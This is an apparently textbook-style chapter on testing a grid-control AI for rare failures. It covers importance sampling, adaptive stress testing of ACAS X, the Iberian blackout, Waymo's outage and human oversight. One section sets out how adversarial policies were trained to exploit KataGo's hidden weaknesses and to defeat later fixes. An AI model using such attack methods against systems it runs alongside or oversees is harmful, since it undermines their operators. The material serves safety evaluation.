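In importance sampling, engineers draw dangerous cases more often than they really occur and then correct for having done so. Let p(x) be the real probability of emergency x and q(x) the probability with which the simulator draws it. Each failure counts as p(x)/q(x) of a failure instead of one, and the estimate is

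(1/n) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over all runs that failed.

Suppose one emergency in 10,000 is a storm that cuts five lines at once, and the grid AI fails in 1 per cent of these storms. This failure then occurs in one emergency in a million. If engineers make half of the simulated emergencies five-line storms, 20,000 runs will include about 10,000 such storms and 100 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The weights add up to 0.02, and dividing by 20,000 gives the correct probability of 10⁻⁶. The standard error is 10 per cent, which plain simulation would need 10⁸ runs to match.

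The method goes wrong when failures also occur where the engineers did not think to look. Suppose the AI also fails in one in a million of the other emergencies, perhaps because of a particular sensor fault. The true failure probability is then 2 × 10⁻⁶. There is only about a 1 per cent chance that this second failure will appear in 20,000 runs, so the engineers will almost certainly report 10⁻⁶, half the true value, with a small standard error. If the second failure does appear, its weight of 2 pushes the estimate to about 10⁻⁴, fifty times too high.

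The weights also get harder to control in a long emergency, because each altered random event contributes its own ratio and the ratios multiply. After hundreds of events, a handful of runs can determine nearly the whole estimate. The engineers have to know p(x) too. If five-line storms are three times as common as they assumed, the estimated probability that such a storm occurs and the AI fails in it will be three times too low, however many runs they do.

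### Splitting

Splitting breaks a rare failure into a chain of more likely steps. On the grid, the stages might be a first overloaded line, a second one, a fall in frequency and eventually a national blackout. Engineers run many simulations until some reach the first stage, save the state of the grid and the AI at that moment, and start new copies from there with different random events. They repeat this at every stage. The probability of a blackout is the probability of reaching the first stage multiplied by the probability of getting from each stage to the next.

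If there are six stages and one run in ten gets through each, the probability of the blackout is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. In the ideal case, 5,400 runs per stage, or 32,400 partial runs in total, estimate this probability with a standard error of about 10 per cent. Without splitting the simulation into stages, the same precision would take 10⁸ complete runs.

The saving depends on choosing stages that lie on the way to failure. When a grid slowly runs short of power, its frequency falls gradually, so successively lower frequencies make good stages. But an AI that suddenly disconnects the wrong line might take the grid from healthy readings to collapse in seconds. Splitting would help very little there, because the runs that look closest to trouble are no more likely than the others to contain the mistake. The copies can also be too similar. If every run in the last stage descends from two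 or three early runs, the engineers have explored two or three emergencies in great detail and may have missed the rest.

### Adaptive stress testing of an aircraft system

Both methods estimate a probability, but engineers who want to fix a system may care more about finding a realistic failure, and a learning program can search for one. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and instructs them to climb or descend. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, was developing ACAS X to replace an older system called TCAS.

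The search program, or agent, tries to make the system under test fail. It controls the disturbances in the simulator, such as how each pilot flies before receiving an instruction, and gets a score at the end of every simulated encounter. It receives a fixed reward for a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Otherwise it loses points in proportion to how far apart the aircraft stayed, which guides it towards closer encounters. Each step also adds the logarithm of the probability of the chosen disturbance, so less likely disturbances lower the score more. Because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, once the agent can produce a near mid-air collision, it scores highest by finding the most likely sequence of events that leads to one.

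The FAA supplied ACAS X as a finished program whose internal state the team could not see. The simulator around it was also complicated, with separate models of sensors, aircraft and pilots. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the agent chose seeds, the starting numbers from which a simulator generates its random events, instead of controlling all of these models directly. The same seeds always produce the same events, so the agent could return to any earlier moment by replaying them. Engineers could test a grid AI the same way without understanding its network.

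Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 simulations for each, and found a near collision in 18 of the encounters. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to the first instruction. The pilot then began to climb from below the other aircraft, and a change of instruction came too late. Another near collision required one aircraft to turn unusually fast while the other descended steeply, a combination that Lee and colleagues considered very unlikely in real operations. They gave their results to the ACAS X development team, and the standards body RTCA accepted the system in September 2018.

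The 18 per cent is the success rate of the search and does not measure the danger to passengers. To estimate that danger, MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran separate simulations without an adversary. In about 6 million encounters, the probability of a near collision was 1.74 × 10⁻⁴ with ACAS X and 2.18 × 10⁻⁴ with TCAS. In another set of 75 million, the probabilities were 3.63 × 10⁻⁴ and 4.36 × 10⁻⁴, respectively. These probabilities apply to simulated encounters in which the aircraft were already close to each other, so they are not rates per flight.

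The probability of the most likely failure does not give the overall failure rate, which is the sum of the probabilities of all possible failure paths. A thousand less likely paths could together contribute more to that rate than the one the agent returns. An unsuccessful search also does not prove that no failure exists. For the other 82 encounters, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a near collision was impossible or the agent had missed it.

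They also developed a version that compares two systems by running both in parallel and rewarding the agent when one fails and the other does not. They used it to compare ACAS X with TCAS. Operators of the grid AI could use it after every update to look for emergencies that the AI handled before the update but no longer does.

### Dense reinforcement learning for cars

A search agent learns slowly when almost nothing it sees is relevant to a crash. Feng and colleagues addressed this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023) by removing the uneventful moments from the training data and joining up the critical ones. They then trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments, and used the importance sampling correction to estimate the ordinary crash rate from the resulting crashes. Their experiment included a real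 automated car on test tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic. The method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than plain testing.

Later work has built on the method, but it still depends on a realistic model of traffic. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) used dense reinforcement learning to create test environments that adapt to the vehicle. He, Feng and colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers use importance sampling to recheck a system after each software update. They knew of no effective solution to the problem of updates already in use. They also noted that earlier research on rare events mostly dealt with probabilities above 10⁻³, while AI systems that control machinery often need failure rates below 10⁻⁶. The grid AI's limit of 10⁻³ per emergency is at the edge of the easier range, largely because every test already starts with a severe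 emergency.

### Rare outputs of language models

Researchers have begun to apply similar statistics to language models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton tried to estimate how often small models would produce a particular word when the probability was too low for random sampling. One method used importance sampling and searched for inputs that lead to the rare word. The other fitted a probability distribution to numbers inside the model and extrapolated it to the rare case. Both did better than random sampling, and importance sampling did best.

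Jones and colleagues studied how to predict bad behaviour among the huge number of requests a model receives after release in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). For each test request, they estimated the probability that the model would respond badly. The highest probabilities rose in a regular pattern as they tried more requests, and they extended this pattern to forecast behaviour across up to about 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested.

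This kind of forecast could help predict the worst response among many similar situations. But it assumes that the pattern continues beyond the data and that later requests come from the same population as the test requests. Grid operators, for example, would not learn much about a solar storm from a forecast based on 3,000 ordinary storms. He and colleagues warn that the assumptions behind extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, often fail in practice.

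### Test cases written by AI agents

Hodge and colleagues have used language models to write tests for a simulated robot, running everything on a laptop. The robot had to visit numbered tiles in order without hitting obstacles. One language model wrote room layouts, a second criticised them and the first revised them. After the robot had attempted a layout 50 times, the program requested similar layouts if the robot had done badly and different ones otherwise.

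The robot had already trained on 15 million random layouts. Hodge and colleagues tested it on 512 layouts from the language models, 512 random layouts, and another 512 random layouts with at least five movable obstacles. The robot succeeded in 82.0 per cent of attempts in the first random set and 79.6 per cent in the second. It succeeded less often in the layouts from the language models and collided with more obstacles. In one of the worst layouts, with a dense cluster of obstacles near the start, it had 89 collisions and ran out of time in 15 of its 50 attempts. The written descriptions that came with the layouts helped the researchers group failures by cause.

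The comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of clever test design from that of harder layouts. The language models usually chose the maximum number of obstacles and tiles, and even random layouts got harder with more obstacles. Some layouts exceeded the ten-obstacle limit of the robot's stated operating domain. The language models also produced almost no layouts in some parts of the space of possible layouts, so Hodge and colleagues recommend using them alongside random generation. The researchers have no absolute measure of how much of that space their tests cover. For a power grid, a language model could use its general knowledge of accidents to suggest unusual combinations, but engineers would still have to estimate how likely each one was.

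### How a search beat superhuman Go programs

The clearest evidence that a superhuman system can have serious hidden weaknesses comes from Go, a board game in which players place stones to surround territory. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It can also search possible continuations before each move, and it plays better when it examines more positions.

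The team trained an adversary only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network for its output in any position but had no access to the network's weights. The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. Its training used 0.13 per cent as much computing as KataGo's. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points.

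The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. They repeated the training and got a new adversary that lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. Training it took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor, about 14 per cent of the computing used for KataGo. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent until one move before it lost the stones.

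More search made KataGo harder to beat but did not remove the weakness.

| KataGo version | Positions KataGo examined per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the passing rule | None (no search) | 100 per cent | 1,048 |
| With the passing rule | 4,096 | 95.7 per cent | 1,052 |
| Original | 4,096 | 97.3 per cent | 1,000 |
| Original | 1 million | 82 per cent | 50 |
| Original | 10 million | 72 per cent | 50 |
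| Retrained against the ring attack, with a retrained adversary | 4,096 | 47 per cent | 400 |
| Retrained against the ring attack, with a retrained adversary | 100,000 | 17.5 per cent | 40 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it examines 4,096 positions per move. Examining 10 million takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. The last two results in the table came after KataGo's developers tried to fix the problem. From December 2022, they started 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The existing adversary's win rate fell steadily, and it lost all 50 games against one retrained version that examined only 32 positions per move. After another 1,155 processor-days of training, the adversary could win again with a slightly different form of the same attack.

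*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defences: training KataGo on hand-made attack positions, training it through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and using a different type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood newly trained adversaries. Most of the reliable attacks were again variations on the ring.

Human amateurs could beat the adversaries at Go. But a Go expert on the original team learned the ring attack from game records and, without help from a computer, won more than 90 per cent of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo program. The adversary also won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never trained against.

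These results show that excellent average performance is poor evidence about the worst case. KataGo was superhuman in the same sense as the grid AI, and people had used it since 2019 without anyone exploiting the weakness, as far as Wang and colleagues know. A targeted search can find failures that years of ordinary play miss. A fix that stops one attack may still leave the system open to a closely related one.

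The Go result applies most directly to a saboteur who can practise against a copy of the grid AI. A storm, by contrast, brings down lines regardless of the AI's weaknesses. He and colleagues similarly distinguish adversarial conditions, which depend on how the system behaves, from natural ones, such as weather. An unusual emergency might also lead the AI into one of its blind spots by accident, but the Go experiments do not show how often a superhuman system fails when nobody is trying to defeat it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

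### When the simulator is wrong

An inaccurate simulator can still help engineers find failures, because they can replay each one on a hardware rig or work through it by hand, and discard any that could not happen on the real grid. Hodge and colleagues cite earlier work in which a crude simulation uncovered faults in a robot's navigation. An estimate of how often failures occur is harder to check, because errors in the simulator change the estimate without producing a specific event that engineers can examine.

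He and colleagues express the problem as an upper limit on the real failure probability:

real failure probability ≤ simulated estimate + sampling error + system error + environment error

Sampling error comes from running a limited number of simulations. System error comes from differences between the simulated AI and its equipment and the real ones, such as a sensor that responds more slowly than its model. Environment error comes from differences between the simulated world and the real one, including how often each kind of emergency happens. More simulations, importance sampling and splitting reduce only the sampling error.

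Suppose engineers estimate that the grid AI fails in one emergency out of a million, with a standard error of 10 per cent. If the simulator wrongly shows a safe outcome in one emergency out of 1,000, the real failure probability is about 0.001, a thousand times higher than the estimate and just over the limit. The estimate is meaningful only if such errors are rarer than about one in a million. The ACAS X simulations also required simplifying assumptions. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the sensors had no noise, and pilots always followed the first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three.

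He et al. suggest comparing simulated and real results, then improving the simulator where they differ most. This works best for common events. To show directly that the grid simulator hides a failure in fewer than one in 1,000 severe emergencies, engineers would need as many real emergencies as they would to test the AI itself, so they would have to wait the same 30,000 years.

Engineers can check parts of the simulator much sooner. Ordinary faults occur often enough to test the models of individual lines and relays, and engineers can measure how a power station responds to a sudden fall in frequency on a normal day. They have far fewer measurements of how all this equipment behaves together while a grid is collapsing, and the estimated probability of a national blackout depends on that behaviour.

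## Emergencies that nobody modelled

The third premise is that good results on modelled emergencies do not show how badly an AI could behave in novel ones. This is correct as a statistical claim, but how much it matters for the grid AI depends on how often novel emergencies happen and whether the people who would otherwise run the grid handle them any better.

### Rare events, new combinations and new mechanisms

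An emergency can be surprising because it is rare, because known faults combine in a new way, or because equipment fails through a mechanism nobody knew about.

Severe solar storms are rare, but engineers have foreseen them and can simulate them. These storms disturb the Earth's magnetic field and drive unwanted currents through long power lines. The Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI) attributes a 2003 blackout in Sweden to such a storm.

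New combinations are harder to cover because there are so many of them. Grid planners follow the N-1 rule, which requires the network to survive the loss of any single component. For a grid with 1,000 major components, that means 1,000 cases. There are 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million groups of three, before considering the weather or the order of the failures. A simulator can generate combinations that nobody has listed, as "Searching for rare failures in simulation" explained. But it gets their effects right only if it models each component correctly under the unusual conditions that the other failures create.

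A new mechanism is missing from the simulator's equations. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) describes one that grid engineers have encountered over about the past ten years. Solar farms and most wind turbines feed the grid through inverters, electronic converters whose behaviour depends on software. When thousands of inverters run in parallel, their controls can interact and make the voltage swing. In northern Scotland in 2021, such swings started and stopped for no apparent reason. A simulator that treated every wind farm as a simple source of power could not have produced these swings, however many times it was run.

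### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds, and more than 50 million people lost power. A panel of 49 experts set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, published its final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's summary, *28 April 2025 Blackout*, describes the event as the first of its kind.

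The blackout began as a voltage problem, but most emergency plans deal with frequency. Frequency falls when power stations generate less than customers use. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between the grid and equipment that briefly stores it. Motors and other equipment with coils absorb reactive power, which lowers the voltage. Heavily loaded lines absorb it too, but lightly loaded lines can produce it and raise the voltage. Reactive power does not travel far well, so operators have to control voltage locally.

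Wind and solar plants, mainly in the south-west, were producing about 70 per cent of Spain's electricity that day. The rules required them to run at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output and did not respond to the voltage. Ten conventional power stations, few of them in the south-west, were responsible for controlling the voltage. There were fewer than usual because one plant had a fire and its replacement did not connect in time.

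In the half hour before the collapse, power on the grid began to swing back and forth at 12:03 and again at 12:19. Operators reconnected ten lines, reduced exports to France and disconnected some reactors (large coils that absorb reactive power). These measures, which followed a protocol shared by the Spanish and French operators, stopped the swings. They also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage, although it was still within its limits at 12:32.

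| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large wind and solar plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts (MW), and smaller ones lost 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, taking 355 MW with it |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnected, with a loss of 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnected, with a loss of 928 MW |
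| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnected |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnected |

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power and left the lines more lightly loaded. Both effects raised the voltage further, which disconnected more plants. As generation disappeared, the frequency fell and triggered automatic load shedding, which cuts off customers to rebalance supply and demand. According to Bialek, the load shedding made the overvoltage worse because the customers' equipment had been absorbing reactive power, but blocking it would not have saved the grid.

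Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the load shedding worked as designed, but the designers had planned mainly for a shortage of generation. Researchers had also paid more attention to low voltage than to high. Some plants disconnected at voltages that the rules required them to withstand. Neither the national operator nor the local networks could monitor most rooftop solar panels, many of which also switched off. Staff had to connect reactors by hand and did not have time to connect them all. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the panel's findings, says that about 58 per cent of reactor capacity was in use at 12:32.

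People disagree about whether the blackout should have been foreseen. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) argues that the conditions "should not have been unexpected or unmanageable". The Spanish operator had already identified the lack of voltage control from renewable plants and was waiting for approval to change the rules. The panel found that the root causes closely resembled those of a 2024 incident in south-east Europe. The blackout therefore looks more like a new combination of known faults than a new mechanism.

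A simulator might still have missed it. If the modellers had assumed that every plant followed the rules, and had left out the rooftop panels, their simulated grid might have survived the same afternoon. An AI trained on it could have learned to stop the swings just as the operators did, and it would have passed every safety test. The investigators' later simulations did show that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but by then they knew how the plants had really behaved.

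### What a clean test record covers

A record of 3,000 clean emergencies supports the full safety claim only if those emergencies are representative of real ones. If they are not, there is a distribution shift, and the guarantee weakens by a calculable amount:

real pfd ≤ pfd on the tested distribution + d

Here d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of emergencies. Suppose one in ten real emergencies lies outside the simulator and the rest follow its distribution exactly. Then d is 0.1. Even if the AI never fails in the simulator, its real pfd could be anywhere from 0 to 0.1, because it could fail in none or all of the emergencies outside the simulator.

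The grid AI may fail in at most one in 1,000 emergencies. If it never fails in the 90 per cent that were modelled, it may fail in at most one in 100 of the unmodelled 10 per cent (0.001/0.1), so it must handle at least 99 per cent of those correctly. If it only just meets its developers' goal of a 10⁻⁴ failure rate in modelled emergencies, the requirement for unmodelled ones rises to about 99.1 per cent.

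No sample exists on which to check this. By the zero-failure rule, 95 per cent confidence would take about 300 emergencies from outside the simulator, all handled without a failure. At one every 100 years, that would take 30,000 years, as long as testing the whole claim without simulation. The engineers also could not keep the emergencies they had collected as a standing test, because once they understood one they would add it to the simulator, and it would no longer represent those that remain outside.

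Testing the AI on emergencies withheld from its training is a partial substitute. Engineers could remove everything related to high-voltage disconnections from the simulator, train the AI, and then test it on the Iberian cascade. Repeating this for many past surprises would give them a sample of emergencies new to the AI. The sample would be biased towards surprises that people later managed to explain, which may be easier than the ones still to come. If the AI had also been trained on text, that text might have included the accident reports.

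By the same calculation, if fewer than one emergency in 1,000 were missing from the simulator, the AI could fail in all of those and still meet its limit. A lot therefore depends on the size of that share, and on whether the AI could recognise such an emergency and hand over to something safer.

### Recognising an unfamiliar situation

A novelty detector scores how unlike the training data each situation looks, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Machine-learning researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines detectors that train only on familiar examples. It proves that in several general settings, including some in which familiar and unfamiliar situations overlap, no method is guaranteed to approach the best possible performance for every kind of unfamiliar situation, even as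 the number of training examples grows.

Detection is difficult because the same training examples are compatible with many different futures. A reading near the edge of the familiar range might come from a slightly unusual normal day or from the start of a new kind of failure, and engineers cannot tell which is more likely from examples of normal days. Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection is learnable, but these restrict what the unfamiliar situations can be like. Grid engineers would have to justify such a restriction without having seen the emergencies it covers.

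Common detectors also have a more practical weakness, which is that many of them reuse the internal features or the confidence of a model trained for another task. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither measures unfamiliarity. A model that has learned to tell cats from dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a cat if the picture contains a feature that separates the two animals. Li, Lu and colleagues found that larger models and more data did not remove the problem.

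In Spain, a detector might have found little wrong. At 12:32 the swings had stopped and the voltage on the transmission network was within its limits. Part of the danger came from the settings of protective equipment at private power plants, which no voltage reading would have revealed. A detector could have noticed that the overall pattern was unusual, but unusual patterns also occur on many afternoons when nothing goes wrong.

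False alarms limit how sensitive a detector can be. A detector that checked the grid every minute and gave a false alarm in 1 per cent of checks would produce about 14 false alarms a day. Limiting them to one a month would require a rate of about one in 44,000 checks, and a threshold that strict would miss more real emergencies.

Even an imperfect detector would help if there were a safe alternative to the AI. Suppose the detector caught 90 per cent of the emergencies outside the simulator and a backup controller handled all of those correctly. Of every 100 severe emergencies, the AI would then face only one from outside the simulator, and it could meet its limit by handling 90 per cent of such emergencies instead of 99. But engineers would need novel emergencies to check the detector's 90 per cent rate, and they have no more of those for testing the detector than for testing the AI.

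### Estimating how often new kinds of emergency appear

Engineers can estimate how often an unknown kind of emergency will occur, even though nobody can list the kinds. The method comes from Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good, who published it in 1953. If engineers have recorded N events, and N₁ kinds of event appear exactly once in the record, the probability that the next event is of a new kind is about N₁/N.

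An event in the record would have been new to someone who had seen only the other events exactly when its kind appears once. This is true of N₁ of the N events, so the share that would have come as a surprise is N₁/N.

Suppose, for illustration, that a record contains 200 grid emergencies, including 12 kinds that appear only once. The estimated chance that the next emergency will be of a new kind is then 12/200, or 6 per cent. If that chance stayed the same, a grid with one severe emergency every 10 years would have about a 46 per cent chance of meeting at least one new kind within a century. If all new kinds also lay outside the simulator, the AI would need to handle about 98.3 per cent of them correctly. The 6 per cent estimate is rough. If another five kinds each appeared twice in the record, its standard error would be about 2.3 percentage points.

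The formula assumes that the events are independent and that the next one comes from the same distribution as the rest, but grids don't fit these assumptions very well. A single country would need 2,000 years to record 200 severe emergencies. Even 30 countries together would need about 67 years, and the equipment would change completely in that time. Bialek notes that around 2010 power engineers agreed that wind and solar could not safely supply more than about 20 to 25 per cent of a grid's power, while the limit on the Irish grid is now 80 per cent. He expects the change to bring problems that nobody knows about yet, so an estimate from old records is probably too low.

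The answer also depends on how finely engineers divide events into kinds. Hardly any event is new if all storms count as one kind, but nearly every event is new if each combination of line, weather and equipment counts separately. Engineers would have to set the categories before looking at the events, ideally so that the same response works for every event in a category.

Records can also miss the important feature of an emergency. European operators classify incidents on a common scale, which counts high voltage as a violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds. According to an extract from the panel's report in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026), Spain's voltage was more than 10 per cent above normal for only 16 seconds. The first European blackout to result from overvoltage therefore included no overvoltage violation in Spain on that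 scale. Someone who sorted incidents by these codes alone could have classified it as a familiar kind of blackout.

A Good–Turing estimate of 6 per cent would therefore be a strong reason not to rely on simulation alone, but an estimate of zero would be much weaker evidence that simulation is enough. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one emergency in 1,000 falls outside the simulator, engineers would need about 3,000 real emergencies that all fell inside it.

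### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, had prepared for traffic light failures. Its software treats a junction with dark lights as one where every driver must stop before proceeding in turn. Sometimes the car also requests confirmation from an employee at a remote centre.

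Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But they sent so many requests for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer. The confirmation procedure dated from the company's early deployment and had worked in smaller power cuts. The Voice of San Francisco reported that a Waymo director testified the cars coped well at first but ran into trouble as the blackout went on into the evening.

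*SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that cars blocked fire engines and buses, and that city officials cited Waymo's own data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The city's emergency staff called Waymo's hotline 31 times and once waited 53 minutes for an answer, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo suspended the service until the next day.

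A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 1,000 cars each request help once every ten hours, and each request takes an employee one minute. That makes 100 requests an hour, and ten employees can handle 600. If a power cut makes half the cars request help twice an hour, those cars alone make 1,000 requests an hour, and the queue grows by at least 400 an hour. A test of one car at one junction without power would not reveal the problem, because the car would stop, request help and get an answer within a minute.

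Philip Koopman, the self-driving safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". Stanford CIS noted that, with so many cars stranded, some were blocking one another. Clearing them might have required moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company treats each car as independent. Neither problem required a new failure mechanism. Power cuts had been foreseen, but the fleet had not faced one on this scale.

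Waymo responded by giving all its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they would hesitate less at dark junctions. Other shared conditions have since stopped several cars at once. In July 2026, cars ran out of charge in holiday traffic (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). In November, several got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

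### Why copies of one model can fail together

Copies of the same AI have the same weights, so they tend to make the same mistake in the same situation, which is a common-cause failure. In *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) warn that shared models, data and suppliers can expose otherwise independent organisations to the same fault. Maps of the physical connections between those organisations would not show this shared exposure.

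Suppose a solar storm hits ten countries that each run a copy of the same grid AI, and in each country the chance that the AI causes a blackout is one in 1,000. If the failures were independent, the chance of ten blackouts at once would be 10⁻³⁰. If the copies always succeeded or failed together, it would be one in 1,000. The expected number of blackouts is 0.01 in both cases, so a safety target set for each country separately would not distinguish between them.

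After a blackout, Spain restored its grid partly with power from France and Morocco. Several regions tried to restart on their own and failed, so operators had to restart them with power from neighbouring zones. If the French and Moroccan grids had run the same AI and collapsed for the same reason, neither country could have sent any power.

Copies of the same AI running different national grids would receive different readings, so they would probably not fail identically. Shared software also lets engineers correct a fault everywhere after it causes a failure in one country. Human operators are not fully independent either, since they learn from the same manuals. In Spain and France, they followed the same protocol and produced the same side effect. But a person can depart from a protocol, and different teams would probably do so in different ways.

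### Whether human operators do better

The strongest objection to the third premise is that nobody has verified human operators for novel emergencies either. Control engineers train on simulated faults that someone thought of in advance. Regulators accept these engineers without any sample of how they handle truly new events, so it seems unfair to demand one from an AI. A more capable AI might also cope better with novelty, because it could have practised on millions of combinations of faults and does not panic or get tired.

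People can handle emergencies that nobody modelled, as the crew of Qantas flight 32 did. On 4 November 2010, an engine on their Airbus A380 burst about four minutes after take-off from Singapore. Fragments cut through wiring, fuel tanks and hydraulic lines, and the crew faced dozens of warnings. Engineers had long known that engines could burst, but no checklist covered this combination of damage. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's 2013 report, the pilots spent about 50 minutes working through the procedures. The landing-distance program gave no answer at first, so they reconsidered their inputs and got a result that left 100 metres of runway to spare. They also tested how the damaged aircraft handled before they approached the runway. None of the 469 people on board was injured.

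The captain, Richard de Crespigny, later described how he stopped trying to follow everything that had failed and asked what still worked. This method does not depend on having seen the problem before. But the crew had unusual advantages. Five pilots were in the cockpit, because two were there to carry out checks, and the aircraft stayed controllable long enough for them to think. One celebrated success is weak evidence of how often crews succeed. The Spanish operators were also trained professionals, but their response to the swings helped create the conditions for the blackout.

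The overall human record on grids is easier to measure, and it falls well short of the grid AI's target. UKERC quotes the power engineer Keith Bell's estimate that one or two major outages a year affect large regions or entire countries somewhere in the world. With roughly 200 countries, that is about one per country every 100 to 200 years. The AI's target allows it to cause only one in 10,000 years. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first includes badly maintained grids and blackouts that no controller could have prevented. Even so, an AI could miss its target by a wide margin and still be safer than the people it replaced.

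A fair comparison would give human teams and the AI the same emergencies, information, time and authority. A separate group would write the emergencies after the AI's training had ended and keep them secret from both sides. The human teams should be typical ones with their usual software, since testing the best crew on its best day, or people without their normal tools, wouldn't show how well human teams usually perform. The organisers would also need to test the AI and the human team working together, because that may be the real alternative to using the AI alone.

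Such a trial would be expensive but possible. If people handled 90 per cent of the emergencies and the AI handled 95 per cent, about 430 emergencies for each side would usually be enough to detect the difference. That result would support the claim that the AI copes better than people with surprises that test writers can invent, but it would not show that the AI handles 99 per cent of the surprises that nobody has invented. Better average results also would not rule out strange weaknesses like those that let amateurs beat superhuman Go programs.

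The objection therefore defeats the argument for keeping human control simply because the AI is unproven, but it gives less support to the claim that the AI meets its limit of one blackout per 10,000 years. A regulator could reasonably accept the AI as an improvement over human control and still have no good grounds for believing that it meets that limit.

### Keeping people in command during a crisis

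Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, propose dividing the work according to the situation. Their paper is an argument about governance and reports no experiment. It sets out four arrangements:

- Full automation is for routine operation and for actions that must take place within milliseconds.
- With a human on the loop, the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can take over. This suits steady operation and maintenance.
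- With a human in the loop, a person must approve each important action beforehand. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend it for restoring a service after a failure.
- With a human in command, people set the goals, limits and priorities within which the AI may act. They reserve this arrangement for crises and unexpected events.

Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI deals with uncertainty it can represent statistically, while a crisis may go beyond anything in its data. They argue that people are better at interpreting the context and weighing competing values. But they acknowledge that stress, overload and bias impair human judgement in a crisis, and conclude that neither people nor AI is sufficient alone.

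Their description fits a controller that has only learned which responses scored well in a simulator. It is a worse fit for general-purpose AI systems, which Thapa and colleagues define partly by their ability to adapt to new circumstances and reason across different sources of information. Even if such a system had never seen an overvoltage cascade, it might work out from the physics of power lines that reconnecting ten of them would raise the voltage. It could also detect that the usual remedy had left too little reactive power in reserve. If it can do this reliably, the fact that an emergency is unfamiliar is no longer enough reason to put a person in charge.

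However, good reasoning needs correct premises. In Spain, it would have helped only if the system had known, or thought to ask, at what voltage the plants would actually disconnect. Success on other unfamiliar problems is some evidence that a system would ask, but it does not establish a failure rate for unfamiliar grid emergencies. The case for human command is stronger where a decision involves values, such as which hospitals and districts should get power first, because the question is then partly who has the right to decide, and greater AI capability does not settle that.

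Speed is also a problem for the proposal. In Spain, about 80 seconds passed between the first loss of generation and the start of the separation from Europe, and more than half of the generation lost in that time disappeared in the last three seconds. No committee could have taken command that quickly. Sharma and Pursiainen's scheme assigns the prevention of fast electrical cascades to automation, so automation would have handled the most dangerous part of this crisis. People could have set limits beforehand, such as a minimum reserve of reactive power, and they had up to 16 hours to make decisions during the restoration.

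A scheme that transfers control in a crisis also needs a way to detect that the crisis has begun. At 12:32, the Spanish operators had just controlled the swings, and the voltage was within its limits. In San Francisco, the cars did recognise that the situation was unusual and requested human help, but there were not enough people to respond.

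## What mathematical proof can and cannot establish

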